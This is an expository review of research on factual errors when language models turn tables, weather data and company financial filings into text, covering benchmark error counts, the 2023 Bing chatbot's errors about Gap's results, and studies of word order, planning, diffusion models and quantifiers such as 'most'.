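*Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data* (Song, Efimov-Zhang and Gardent, August 2026) reports results for six newer models on the same 500 test records. All six models came out in 2025, so they were no longer the newest when the paper was published. The records were no longer fresh, because Kasner and Dušek had already put them online with the texts their models had generated.

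OpenAI's GPT-5.1 served as the main judge and used the same four categories. It found the following average numbers of errors per text.

| Model and parameters | General facts | Ice hockey | Weather | Phones | Health |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 1 billion | 1.71 | 2.80 | 4.66 | 4.03 | 3.14 |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 0.56 | 0.28 | 4.98 | 0.44 | 0.90 |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion | 0.74 | 1.38 | 6.10 | 1.22 | 2.11 |
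| Qwen3, 8 billion | 0.27 | 0.59 | 3.37 | 1.17 | 1.20 |
| Qwen3, 32 billion | 0.45 | 0.63 | 2.53 | 0.49 | 0.99 |
| GPT-4.1, size not public | 0.12 | 0.37 | 0.76 | 1.05 | 0.53 |

Larger models usually made fewer errors. On hockey, the Gemma model with 27 billion parameters made a tenth as many as the one with 1 billion. On weather, the larger model made slightly more, and a second judge, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, also counted more errors for it (6.52 against 5.37). Possibly, though this is a guess, the larger model wrote more detailed forecasts and so had more figures to get wrong.

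GPT-4.1 did much better than the other models on weather, but GPT-5.1 still found at least one error in 49% of its forecasts, compared with 11% of its outputs for general facts, 26% for hockey, 38% for health and 57% for phones. About 70% of GPT-4.1's errors were statements that GPT-5.1 could not check against the data. In the 100 phone descriptions, GPT-5.1 counted 104 of these uncheckable statements and only one that contradicted the data. "Sleek and compact design", which GPT-4 marked in one of GPT-3.5's descriptions in 2024, is an example of an uncheckable statement. The errors of the 2024 open models were mostly contradictions, so the GPT-4.1 results fit Dušek's remark that errors have become more subtle.

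### Comparing 2024 with 2026

The open models averaged 9.1 errors per weather forecast in 2024, and GPT-4.1 averaged 0.76 in the later study. But GPT-4 marked the errors in the earlier texts and GPT-5.1 marked those in the later ones, so the difference of 8.3 may reflect both the change in the models writing the forecasts and the change in the model judging them.

Error counts depend heavily on which model is the judge. For the same phone descriptions by the largest Qwen3 model, GPT-5.1 counted 0.49 errors per text and Gemini 2.5 Pro counted 0.10. For the same model's forecasts, GPT-5.1 counted 2.53 and Gemini 3.69, so neither judge is consistently stricter. The counts also depend on the judge's instructions. Song and colleagues told their judges to accept rounded values and to count repetitive wording as one error. A judge that followed these instructions would have accepted "62.3 years"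 for Djibouti.

Even so, the newer models are very probably more accurate. On weather, 9.1 is twelve times 0.76, whereas the two judges of 2026 differed by a factor of about 1.5 on the same texts, and people and GPT-4 differed by at most a factor of two in 2024. The Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters is about the size of the open models from 2024, and it made 3.4 errors per forecast by GPT-5.1's count and 4.2 by Gemini's. This suggests that models of equal size improved less, though GPT-5.1 still found an error in 98% of this model's forecasts. Using GPT-5.1 to check the published texts from 2024 would give a proper comparison, but Song and colleagues tested only newer models.

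### Training a small model on a larger one's texts

Song and colleagues mainly wanted to make a small model more accurate without human-written examples for the five subjects. They used knowledge distillation, in which a small model, the student, learns from texts written by a large one, the teacher. Their main student was the Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters, and its teacher had 32 billion.

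For most subjects, they first trained the teacher on WebNLG, a collection of about 40,000 small sets of facts with matching human-written texts. The teacher then wrote texts for 100 records per subject from outside the test set, and for many altered versions of them. Some versions left out parts of a record. A hockey record has eight parts, and keeping at least one of them gives 2⁸ − 1 = 255 versions, so 100 records became 25,500. Other versions swapped values between records or changed numbers, to stop the student from memorising particular records. The student then trained on these records and the teacher's texts, with the usual loss for predicting each token.

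GPT-5.1 counted these errors per text:

| Subject | Small model before training | Small model after training | Its teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 0.74 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Ice hockey | 1.38 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Weather | 6.10 | 2.01 | 1.86 |
| Phones | 1.22 | 0.65 | 0.49 |
| Health | 2.11 | 0.36 | 0.43 |

The student made fewer errors than GPT-4.1 on every subject except weather. On each subject it was close to its teacher, as expected, because the training loss treats the teacher's mistakes as correct answers. Training the small model directly on WebNLG, without a teacher, made it worse on four of the five subjects. The directly trained model's forecasts grew to an average of 767 tokens, with 16.7 errors each.

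The altered records were important to the method. With the WebNLG-trained teacher, the version trained on 500 real records per subject made 1.12 errors per health caption, compared with 0.36 for the version trained on altered copies of 100. Song and colleagues suggest that the shortened records are easier examples, which the teacher is more likely to describe correctly.

These results are somewhat inflated, because Song and colleagues tried several versions of the training and chose the best one for each subject using scores on the test records. Three of the researchers also checked 240 texts for errors, covering 12 records per subject. They too found that errors fell on all five subjects, including from 1.50 to 0.22 per text on hockey and from 3.89 to 1.67 on weather.

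A model can also make fewer errors by writing less. The student's hockey summaries shrank from 63 tokens to 38 on average, and the published example gives the teams, the date and the final score but no goals by period. To check for this effect, Song and colleagues had GPT-5.1 rate how much of the important content each text covered, from 1 to 5. The rating rose from 3.82 to 3.97 on hockey and from 3.20 to 3.85 on phones, but fell from 2.78 to 2.57 on weather. Omissions are therefore unlikely to explain most of the gains, although they may have helped a little with the weather forecasts.

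The forecasts remained unreliable after training. GPT-5.1 found an error in 70% of them and Gemini in 96%. Song and colleagues give an example of the student's work, a forecast for the town of Goulding in the United States. It predicts 7.46°C and overcast skies for 4 January, but that is the reading for 6 p.m. on 3 January. It predicts 17.19°C and heavy rain for 7 January, but the four readings in the data for that day are all overcast, and none is above 16.6°C.

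## Company accounts and annual reports

In February 2023, Microsoft demonstrated a chatbot built into its search engine, Bing. A Microsoft vice president asked it for the main points of the clothing company Gap's latest quarterly results, and it replied with a tidy list of figures. Several were wrong, but the mistakes drew little attention for days, according to *Google wasn’t the only one to make errors in its A.I. demo* (Gordon, 2023). The independent researcher Dmitri Brereton found them by checking the answers against the companies' documents. *Bing AI Can't Be Trusted* (AI Incident Database, 2023) reproduces his post, which quotes the chatbot's sentences.

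The table compares those sentences with the results release from Gap Inc. (2022). Gross margin is the share of sales left after subtracting the cost of the goods, and operating margin is the share left after also subtracting running costs. Adjusted figures leave out items the company considers unusual. A basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point.

| Bing's chatbot | Gap's release | Kind of error |
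|---|---|---|
| Net sales of $4.04 billion, up 2% | The same | None |
| Adjusted gross margin of 37.4% | 37.4% reported, 38.7% adjusted | Copied, with the wrong label |
| Merchandise margin down 370 basis points | Down 480 reported, 370 adjusted | None, if adjusted |
| Adjusted operating margin of 5.9% | 4.6% reported, 3.9% adjusted | Calculated or invented |
| Adjusted earnings per share of $0.42 | $0.77 reported, $0.71 adjusted | Invented |
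| Full-year sales growth in the low double digits | Fourth-quarter sales down by mid-single digits, no full-year figure | Invented |
| Full-year operating margin of about 7% | No forecast | Invented |
| Full-year earnings per share of $1.60 to $1.75 | No forecast | Invented, or from an older release |

Brereton called the 5.9% completely made up, but it can be derived from Gap's figures. Gap's reported operating income of $186 million included an $83 million gain from selling a distribution centre and a $53 million impairment charge (a write-down). Removing both gives the adjusted figure of $156 million (186 − 83 + 53), or 3.9% of sales. Adding back the charge without subtracting the gain gives $239 million (186 + 53), or 5.9% of sales. This fits the chatbot's description of its figure as adjusted for impairment charges, but it could be a coincidence. The figure also differs from the correct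 3.9% by only one digit.

The chatbot's earnings forecast may come from the wrong year. In May 2021, Gap Inc. (2021) forecast adjusted earnings of $1.60 to $1.75 per share for fiscal 2021, the same range the chatbot gave for fiscal 2022. The other two forecasts in the 2021 release differ from the chatbot's, so the matching range could also be chance.

People who checked the chatbot's work made similar mistakes. Brereton wrote that the merchandise margin fell by 480 basis points after adjustment, but 480 is the unadjusted figure, and the chatbot's adjusted figure of 370 was right. Gordon reported that the chatbot had forecast sales for the coming quarter, but the chatbot's sentence was about the full year.

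### Restoring hidden numbers

*FAITH* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) measured the error rates of 16 language models by hiding numbers in real annual reports and asking the models to restore them. The reports were the 10-K filings that 453 large US companies submitted to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the market regulator, in 2024. The hidden numbers came from the section in which managers discuss the year's results.

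Each model received the sentence with a blank, the sentences on either side, all the tables in the section and the sentence introducing each table. The input averaged about 12,800 characters and 19 tables. The models had to write out their reasoning before answering.

A hidden number is only a fair test if it has one right answer, agrees with the rest of the report, and can be worked out from what the model sees. Zhang and colleagues therefore selected numbers in several steps:

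- They drew ten random sentences from each report and used software to find numbers with a unit or scale, such as "$" or "million".
- GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each judged whether the tables and text were enough to recover the number. Only numbers on which all three said yes stayed in.
- Where a blank such as "revenue increased by ___" could take either a percentage or an amount, a hint told the model which to give.

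This left 2,406 numbers. To test the filter, financial experts had labelled 1,124 numbers from nine companies by hand and found 300 recoverable. All three models accepted 287 numbers, including 276 of those 300. The filter therefore accepts few unrecoverable numbers, but it also drops 24 recoverable ones, which are probably harder than average. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this may make their test slightly too easy.

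They sorted the numbers into four levels of difficulty:

- **Direct lookup** needs one table cell (1,606 numbers).
- **Comparative calculation** uses one measure across periods or categories, such as a year's growth in revenue (635 numbers).
- **Bivariate calculation** combines two measures, such as gross profit and revenue (135 numbers).
- **Multivariate calculation** needs three or more measures or a chain of steps (10 numbers).

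Each model classified its own reasoning. A number's level was the most common label among the models that restored it correctly. The counts for the levels add up to 2,386, so 20 numbers have no level, presumably because no model restored them correctly.

These are the percentages that seven of the models restored correctly, counting both the number and its unit:

| Model | All | Lookup | Comparative | Bivariate | Multivariate |
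|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.6 | 97.0 | 82.6 | 94.1 | 80.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.9 | 91.8 | 94.0 | 96.3 | 90.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.2 | 91.1 | 90.4 | 77.8 | 30.0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 88.2 | 89.7 | 89.0 | 80.7 | 70.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 47.5 | 47.8 | 49.9 | 43.7 | 10.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 37.0 | 34.7 | 40.9 | 53.3 | 10.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 15.2 | 16.3 | 12.8 | 17.0 | 0.0 |

Claude's 82.6% is almost certainly a misprint, since its overall score would require about 96% at that level.

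Zhang and colleagues conclude that models become less reliable as the reasoning gets more complex. These results support that only weakly, because Gemini did slightly better on comparative and bivariate calculations than on lookups, and a single number at the hardest level changes the score by ten percentage points. The 300 numbers that experts had chosen and sorted are better evidence. On those, GPT-4.1 scored 93.9% on lookups, then 87.9% and 72.7% on the next two levels. Of the eight hardest numbers, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 each got three right, and Gemini got six.

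Many failures came from units and scales. Gemini gave the right value for 97.8% of the numbers, compared with Claude's 95.8%, but lost first place because its answers more often had a missing or wrong unit. Scale errors, such as "$150" instead of "$150 million", are more serious. Correcting scale errors alone would raise Llama 3.3 70B's score from 37.0% to 57.7%, so they account for about a third of its errors. Llama 3.3 70B did worse than the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B here but twice as well on the experts' numbers, so the exact scores of the weaker models should be treated with caution.

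### The price of a share in a shopping centre

One of the sentences reports that in January 2023 a property fund bought 90% of a venture for a hidden amount. The venture then bought a shopping centre called Mohawk Commons for $62.1 million. The hidden amount was $20.2 million.

It can't be found in any table cell. One table gives the reporting company's stake in Mohawk Commons as 18.1%, and its share of the mortgage as $7.2 million. The rest takes three steps:

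1. The whole mortgage is 7.2 ÷ 0.181 = $39.8 million.
2. The buyers' own money is the price minus the mortgage, 62.1 − 39.8 = $22.3 million.
3. The fund's 90% of that is $20.1 million.

Gemini 2.5 Pro followed this route. It took the mortgage as $39.7 million and the buyers' money as $22.4 million, and got $20.2 million, which was marked correct. More exact arithmetic gives $20.1 million, which would have been marked wrong. The scoring rule rounds both numbers to the precision of the coarser one, so "$20 million" would have passed. The figures in the table are themselves rounded, so they are consistent with any answer from about $19.7 million to $20.4 million.

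GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 both calculated 90% of the purchase price and answered $55.9 million. The multiplication was correct and the sentence reads well with that figure in it, but both models left out the mortgage, so the answer was nearly three times too high.

### What makes accounts hard

Accounts contain many numbers that look alike and depend on headings for their meaning. Nandula (2026), in *Show Your Work*, tested how well ten small models, with between 7 and 21 billion parameters, handle such numbers. The models answered 1,000 questions about recent annual and quarterly reports from 45 US companies. Each question came with three pages. The model had to give the number and its scale, name the page and quote the line containing the number, or answer that the number wasn't there.

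A program then checked that the quoted line was on the page and contained the number. Across the ten models, 944 wrong answers passed this check. Of these, 57% had the wrong scale or unit, 30% came from the right line but the wrong period or column, and 13% were for the wrong item. These percentages partly reflect the choice of questions, since one question group in eight was about units and per-share figures.

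A table headed "in millions" shows $1.5 billion as 1,500. A model that copies the cell without the heading gets the digits right but the amount wrong by a factor of a million. In 30 of Nandula's questions, the page with the answer didn't state the units. Percentages cause a similar problem. *FinSAgent* (2026), which describes a system for answering questions about filings, lists confusing percentages with basis points as a type of error.

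Accountants usually write negative numbers in brackets, so (2,874) means −2,874. Companies differ in which items they treat as negative, so an expense of 500 may appear as 500 in one company's accounts and as (500) in another's. *FinVerBench* (2026) had to allow for this when planting errors in financial statements. Nandula didn't grade whether models got the sign right, because companies display signs so inconsistently. The test therefore can't show how often models turn a loss into a gain.

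Language models may take a figure from the wrong column when a report shows several periods side by side. One of Nandula's questions asked for Bank of America's net change in derivatives in the first nine months of 2025. That line of the report has four values: (1,496), 636, (2,874) and 3,145. The right answer was 3,145 million, but Qwen3.5-9B, the most accurate model in the test, answered −2,874 million. The columns are probably the third quarters of 2026 and 2025, followed by the first nine months of each year, so the model seems to have picked the right length of time but the wrong year. On the main financial statements, the ten models averaged 79% accuracy on current figures and 67% on those of the previous period.

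**Restated years.** A company may revise a past year's figures, for example after correcting a mistake or moving a business from one division to another. Two reports can then give different official figures for the same year. FAITH largely avoids this because each question uses a single report.

Gap's release reports two cash figures over the same nine months, an outflow of $112 million for "net cash from operating activities" and an outflow of $689 million for "free cash flow", which also counts $577 million of spending on property and equipment. Because the names are similar, a summary that swapped the two figures would still look normal.

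US accounting rules define reported figures, but each company decides what to leave out of its adjusted ones. Gap Inc. warns that its adjusted measures may differ from those with similar names at other companies. So when Bing's chatbot compared Gap with Lululemon, another clothing company, it could have misled readers even if it had copied every number correctly.

### Single questions in 2026

The strongest models now rarely get single items wrong. *VeriFin* (2026) describes a program that checks models' financial claims and tests it on 600 items from company filings. GPT-5.5 appears to have got 597 of the 600 right. The older and much smaller Qwen2.5-7B appears to have got 108 of 590 right, with another ten left undecided. These counts assume that the paper's abbreviated column headings stand for true and false acceptances and rejections, as the totals suggest.

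In Nandula's test, small models answered between 17% and 83% of the answerable questions correctly with a valid quotation. When an answer failed a check, Nandula told the model which one and let it try again. This raised accuracy by up to 3.9 percentage points, but it never reduced the number of wrong answers that passed, and increased it significantly for four models. A model can pass by finding a line that contains its wrong number. Letting the models reason at length reduced the number of wrong answers that passed for all five that could do so. For GLM-4.6V-Flash, it fell from 110 to 61 per 1,000 questions.

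In practice, software often has to find the relevant pages before a model can answer a question about a report. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) compared twenty models on questions about financial reports. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both beat the human score of 82.8%. But across all twenty models, accuracy was 77.9% when the search supplied enough of the text and 12.0% when it didn't. A model can't make up for a missing page by reading better, although it could still respond that the supplied text doesn't contain the answer.

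Questions that span several reports are harder too. *Fin-RATE* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models, including GPT-5, on 7,500 questions about the filings of 43 companies. Accuracy was 18.6% lower on questions that followed one company over several years, and 14.35% lower on questions that compared companies, than on questions about a single passage. The models confused years and companies and invented comparisons. Language models wrote the questions and graded the answers, though people reviewed each question before it was included.

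### Whole investment memos

Luo, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation*, studied the task closest to the Bing demonstration. Four AI systems each wrote a memo of 900 to 1,200 words on each of 30 large companies for each of 12 quarters, using only the companies' official documents. A program split the 1,440 memos into 77,272 claims and compared them with the same documents.

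The last column below, which is not from the study, applies the formula for independent errors from the first section, 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, to each system's error rate and average number of claims.

| System | Claims per memo | Claims contradicted | Memos with at least one | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex (GPT-5.5) | 63 | 1.77% | 37% | 68% |
| Claude Code (Sonnet 4.6) | 50 | 1.28% | 41% | 47% |
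| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 48 | 1.17% | 40% | 43% |
| Qwen3.8-flash | 53 | 1.19% | 41% | 47% |

Codex had the highest error rate per claim but the lowest share of memos with an error, because its errors were concentrated in fewer memos. Of its 402 contradicted claims, 132 were false statements that a company had not disclosed a figure, and one memo could contain several of these. All four systems had similar shares of memos with an error, although Codex and Claude Code can run programs on the files and the other two received the documents in a single prompt.

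Depending on the system, wrong values made up 61% to 88% of contradicted claims, and wrong growth calculations made up 6% to 25%. An investment practitioner who read some of the memos closely found that systems had swapped neighbouring rows of a forecast table, given growth the wrong sign, and treated operating cash flow and free cash flow as the same thing.

The true error rates are probably higher than reported. The program counted a claim as an error only if the documents directly contradicted it, and left 5% to 11% of claims unresolved. People rechecked 200 of the contradictions and confirmed 188, so most of the reported errors were real. The number of errors the program missed is unknown because the paper still has placeholders instead of results for the accepted claims.

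A published example shows what the program could miss. Codex's memo on the retailer Home Depot gives net sales of $39.7 billion for the quarter, then sales of $52.8 billion for building materials, $51.8 billion for decor and $48.6 billion for hardlines (goods such as tools). These add up to $153.2 billion, almost four times the company's total, so they are very probably full-year figures. The program rated all three claims "partially verified" because one of the two figures in each matched the documents. The memo also reports a 0.3% fall in decor sales, and in the next sentence states that nothing it listed had declined. The program rated that statement "partially verified" as well.

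## Comparisons, counts and words such as "most"

Codex falsely claimed that nothing in its Home Depot list had declined. No single figure in the accounts can confirm this, because the claim covers every item in the list. Comparisons, counts, superlatives and statements with "most" also depend on several cells of a table. In 2020, Chen and colleagues built a dataset called LogicNLG to test whether language models could write such sentences correctly. They also proposed an explanation for the errors, based on the order in which a model writes its words.

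### Word order and logical order

Chen and colleagues give the example "Colombia has 2 more silver medals than Canada", about the medal table from the first section. The "2" is the difference between Colombia's three silver medals and Canada's one. To calculate it, the writer has to know that the sentence is a comparison, that it is about silver and that the other country is Canada. But a model that writes from left to right has to write the "2" before "more", "silver" and "Canada". Chen and colleagues call this a mismatch between sequence order and logical order. They add that the model can't go back once it has written a wrong number such as "5".

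The table below shows which true sentences are still possible after each number. It covers sentences that count Colombia's medals or compare them with one other country's, leaving out ties.

| "Colombia has …" | True ways to continue |
|---|---|
| 0 | bronze medals |
| 1 | gold medal; fewer gold or bronze than Mexico |
| 2 | more silver than Canada; fewer gold, bronze or total medals than Canada; fewer total medals than Mexico |
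| 3 | silver medals |
| 4 | medals in total |
| 5 | none |

A copied sentence also puts the number first, but it is easier to finish correctly. Each number in Colombia's row belongs to one column, so after "3" the model only has to write "silver". After "2 more", it has to choose both a colour and a country, and only one of the six combinations is true.

Counting all the possible sentences gives a similar result. The pattern "Colombia has 3 silver medals" produces 12 sentences with numbers from 0 to 3 and three colours, and 3 of them are true. The comparison produces 36 sentences with numbers from 1 to 3, "more" or "fewer", three colours and two countries, and 5 of them are true.

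A model that writes from left to right could still produce the correct number by working out the whole comparison internally before it writes "2". The explanation therefore depends on how much of this work models do in advance. Putting the difference last also avoids the problem, as in "Canada won 1 silver medal and Colombia won 3, which is 2 more".

### What the models of 2020 could do

LogicNLG contains about 37,000 true sentences on 7,392 Wikipedia tables, mainly about sport, politics and entertainment. The sentences average 11 words, and each requires some inference, such as finding a maximum or counting rows. Chen and colleagues trained several small networks on this dataset alone, as well as versions of GPT-2 and BERT, which had already learned from large amounts of other text. Because the full table made their results much worse, GPT-2 and BERT received only the columns that the human-written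 sentence used, which gave them a hint about what to write.

Chen and colleagues used three automatic measures of fidelity, their word for faithfulness:

- **SP-Acc** is the share of a model's sentences that come out true when software translates them into small programs and runs these on the table.
- **NLI-Acc** is the share of sentences that a trained classifier judges the table to support.
- **Adv-Acc** uses pairs of human-written sentences, one true and one made false by a small change, such as "more" to "less". It is the share of pairs in which the model gives the true sentence a higher probability, so guessing would score 50%.

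They measured fluency partly by perplexity, which shows how badly a model predicts human-written sentences. A perplexity of 6.8 means that the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 6.8 equally likely words each time. These are the results for the larger of their two GPT-2 models, with four kinds of training:

| Training | Perplexity | SP-Acc | NLI-Acc | Adv-Acc |
|---|---|---|---|---|
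| Standard | 6.8 | 44.7% | 74.6% | 64.3% |
| With a penalty for false variants | 10.1 | 44.1% | 73.0% | 65.4% |
| With a reward for passing the SP-Acc test | 10.0 | 45.5% | 73.3% | 63.7% |
| Template first | Not reported | 45.3% | 76.4% | 66.0% |

The penalty and the reward each improved only the measure it targeted, by about one percentage point. Both made the model much worse at predicting human-written sentences, and human readers found more nonsense in the output. Chen and colleagues reported this trade-off between fluency and fidelity.

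The template method was meant to fix the word-order problem. The model first wrote a sentence with gaps for names and numbers, then wrote it again with the gaps filled, so it had already written "more" and "than" when it chose the number. All three fidelity scores rose compared with standard training, but by less than two points. If word order was the main problem, that is a small gain, although the template didn't tell the model which country would fill the last gap.

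Graduate students in computer science read a sample of 200 sentences and judged only slightly more than 20% to be logically correct, even for the best model. The template-first model's NLI-Acc of 76% was therefore far too high as an estimate of correctness. Chen and colleagues also tested the automatic measures on pairs of true and false sentences. The program-based measure was right 60% of the time and the classifier 65%. Such scores may help to rank models, but they don't measure what share of sentences is true.

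The best model did well at putting two things in order and at relating two rows to each other. It was reasonably good at superlatives and counts, much worse at words such as "only", and unable to calculate sums or averages. In one published example, GPT-2 described a table of six basketball games and wrote that the Golden State Warriors had played Seattle twice, although the table lists only one such game.

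### Supplying the logic

*Logic2Text* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2020), by part of the same team, tested how much of the failure came from the reasoning and how much from the wording. It gave GPT-2 a small program along with each table. For a table of OPEC members, one program selects the row with the latest joining date and gives its country as Angola. GPT-2 only had to turn this into a sentence such as "Angola was the latest country to join".

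With these programs, 82.4% of GPT-2's sentences were factually correct, compared with 20.2% for the best LogicNLG model, which had only the table. The two figures come from different datasets and raters, but those differences are unlikely to explain such a large gap. GPT-2's main difficulty was finding something true to write. Still, more than one sentence in six was wrong even when the program already contained the answer.

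*LoFT* (Zhao, Qi and colleagues, 2023) automated the first step. Its software generated programs that were true of a table, a language model put them into words, and a classifier removed doubtful sentences. Four experts judged 75% of the resulting sentences about LogicNLG tables to be faithful, compared with 71.5% for R2D2, a 2022 system that worked without such programs, so supplying the logic had become less important. One of R2D2's errors was the sentence "Bruce Fleisher had the highest earnings of any player with 13,990,356". The amount is correct, but Fleisher ranks fourth of the five golfers in the table.

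### Working out the comparison first

Current models sometimes represent a word internally before they write it. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, gave Qwen3 models sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The next word should be "an", but only because "accountant" comes after it. In the 14-billion-parameter model, they found internal features that represented the later word, and the model became worse at writing "an" when they switched these features off.

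Another of their tests is closer to the medal sentence. If four of five dogs leave, the model should continue "Now there" with "is", because the number that follows is 1. The models with fewer than 14 billion parameters could calculate the 1, but they tended not to use it in time to choose the verb and produced phrases such as "there are 1 dog".

Planning over longer distances seems less common. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment in which Claude 3.5 Haiku completed a rhyme for "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before the model began the next line. But Hanna and Ameisen found that even the larger Qwen3 models seldom planned a line around its rhyme. In *Where's the Plan?* (2026), Ma and Rui could read information about the coming rhyme from models in three families at the line break, but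 only Gemma-3-27B relied on it when it wrote the rhyme.

Chen and colleagues' claim that left-to-right models can't take later words into account is therefore too strong for 2026 models. But none of these experiments used tables, and a table comparison may require a model to determine a colour, a direction and a country before it writes the number.

Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Out of Order*, measured how accuracy changes when a model has to give its answer before writing out its reasoning. They hid numbers in texts of about 1,000 tokens and asked for the result of a formula such as (X + Y) × Z. Qwen2.5-7B, which writes from left to right, was right 91.8% of the time when it wrote out its reasoning first, but 29.4% of the time when it had to give the answer first.

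This is good evidence for the order explanation, because the model and the questions were the same. It also suggests that letting the model do its working before it writes the report would be an easy improvement. Reasoning models do this by default, because they are trained to write out intermediate steps before they answer. They can calculate the difference in silver medals first and then copy the "2" into the sentence, whatever the word order.

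Reasoning models still make mistakes about tables. *FreshTab* (Onderková, Plátek and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on writing short statements about Wikipedia tables from February to May 2025. Two of them, Magistral and a version of DeepSeek R1, were reasoning models. On a set of tables balanced by topic, these two failed to produce a valid answer in 5% to 10% of cases because their reasoning reached a dead end.

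Some of the errors people found had little to do with word order. A table listed the awards won by one film, *Bird*, and a model concluded that *Bird* had won more awards than any other film at the festival. Better arithmetic would not have prevented this error, because the model had misunderstood what the table covered. Another statement ranked Myanmar second for the number of people missing after an earthquake and added that this number equalled the total for all countries.

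The models made fewer errors on new tables than on the older LogicNLG tables, which had the same mix of topics. Onderková and colleagues attribute this partly to the models writing simpler statements, such as "France is in qualifying group D", so a low error rate can mean that a model attempted fewer comparisons. They also found that judgements from TAPEX, a newer classifier of the same type as NLI-Acc, barely correlated with human judgements (0.11), while those from Llama 3.3 70B, a language model used as a judge, had a correlation of 0.53.

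### Models that don't write from left to right

Diffusion language models start with a row of blanks and predict all of them at once. At each step, they typically keep the predictions with the highest probability and predict the rest again. Such a model could fill in "silver" and "Canada" first and the "2" last, so the mismatch between word order and logical order should affect it less.

Being able to fill in text in any order helps to some extent when the answer must come first. In Yu and colleagues' test, putting the answer first lowered the diffusion model LLaDA's accuracy only from 69.0% to 57.3%. When they also forced LLaDA to write from left to right, its accuracy was 47.2%, about ten percentage points lower than with the free order. For simple sums, LLaDA filled in the answer after about 10 of its 256 steps. For the hardest formula, it did so after about 200 steps, but got only one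 of 109 answers right. When LLaDA and a separate left-to-right model could both write their reasoning first, the left-to-right model was clearly more accurate.

Letting a model fill in words in any order can also make it less accurate. In *Answer First, Reason Later*, Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) found that diffusion models often fix the final answer before filling in the reasoning that appears above it. This happened in about a quarter of responses to 1,069 school arithmetic problems when the model was told to think step by step. Accuracy rose from 74% to 83% when the researchers let the model fix words only near the start of the unfinished text.

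In a multiple-choice version, holding back only the answer for about half of the steps raised LLaDA's accuracy from 86.7% to 90.0%. Holding back a word of the reasoning for just as long raised it only to 87.5%, so the timing of the answer matters in itself. *The Flexibility Trap* (2026) reports that the problems diffusion models can solve in free order are largely ones they can also solve from left to right.

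*A Diagnostic Study of Faithfulness in Diffusion Language Models for Table-to-Text Generation* (Merimi, El Marrakchi and Satouf, 2026) is the most direct study of tables. It compared two diffusion models, LLaDA and MDLM, with two old left-to-right models, GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, on 500 examples. Each input contained a few selected cells from a Wikipedia table, and a classifier estimated the probability that the cells supported the model's text. The scores below are averages from tests with no worked examples in the instructions.

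| Model | Type | Parameters | Support score |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA | Diffusion | 8 billion | 0.78 |
| GPT-2 | Left to right | 0.117 billion | 0.52 |
| GPT-Neo | Left to right | 1.3 billion | 0.44 |
| MDLM | Diffusion | 0.6 billion | 0.27 |

LLaDA did best, but it is also by far the largest of the four models. MDLM did worst, although it also writes without a fixed order. The study therefore gives little reason to attribute LLaDA's result to diffusion, and Merimi and colleagues warn against generalising to either type of model. Most importantly for comparisons, the task was to describe the selected cells, which seldom requires the kind of inference that LogicNLG requires.

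The kinds of error did differ. In a sample of 30 texts per model, with three worked examples in the instructions, GPT-2 often switched to an unrelated subject, while LLaDA more often stayed on the subject but named the wrong person. The researchers judged 47% of LLaDA's texts faithful, and none of GPT-2's or GPT-Neo's. The published shares for LLaDA add up to 120%, so they are rough at best.

One input contained only the year 2016, the film title *Kids in Love* and the role of Evelyn. LLaDA generated "Maisie Williams starred as Evelyn". The human-written description names Alma Jodorowsky, who was not in the selected cells either. When the instructions included five such descriptions as examples, LLaDA's texts became more like the human ones, but its support score fell from 0.78 to 0.52. It probably learned from the examples to supply names that were not in the input, much as the basketball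 systems learned to announce the next game.

Reasoning models and diffusion models still make these errors. In the experiments so far, writing out the comparison first helps much more than generating words in any order.

### What "most" means

In "Most patients over 60 have high cholesterol", the first word already depends on two groups that the sentence has not yet named. Eida, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *From Tables to Quantified Statements*, tested how well models use "most" and similar words, which linguists call quantifiers. Each quantifier states a relation between two sets. Call the set that the sentence is about R and the set with the stated property S. The standard meaning of "most" is then:

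most(R, S) is true if and only if |R ∩ S| > ½ |R|

Here |R| is the number of members of R, and R ∩ S contains the members of R that are also in S. So "most" means that more than half of the members of R are in S. "All" means that every member of R is in S, "some" means that at least one is, and "no" means that none is.

One table in the study lists 15 invented patients. Six have arthritis, and four of those six don't smoke, so "Most arthritis patients are non-smokers" is true. But "Most non-smokers have arthritis" is false, because the table has ten non-smokers and only those same four have arthritis.

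GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, wrote that most patients older than 60 had cholesterol above 200. The statement is false because "most" means more than half, and only three of the six patients over 60 had cholesterol above 200. It would have been true if one more of them had.

To use "most" correctly, a model has to select the right rows, count them, count those with the property in question and compare the two numbers. It can make a mistake at any of these steps even if every value it mentions is correct.

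### Four models and their own checkers

For a task they call STAT-TO-TEXT, Eida and colleagues used GPT-5.5 to invent 100 tables with 15 rows and 5 to 10 columns each, on subjects such as health, farming and sport. Four open models from 2024 and 2025 then wrote 20 statements about each table. The researchers asked the models for a mixture of claims with "all", "most", "no", "at least one" and "if".

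People can't easily check thousands of such statements, so each model also wrote Python programs to check its own statements. It received the statements and the column headings but not the table's values, so that it would write a general test instead of one that fits particular numbers. For each statement, it wrote a function that selects the relevant rows, applies the condition and returns "true" or "false" with a short explanation. For "Most arthritis patients are non-smokers", the function would select the rows with arthritis, calculate the share of non-smokers and test whether it is above one half.

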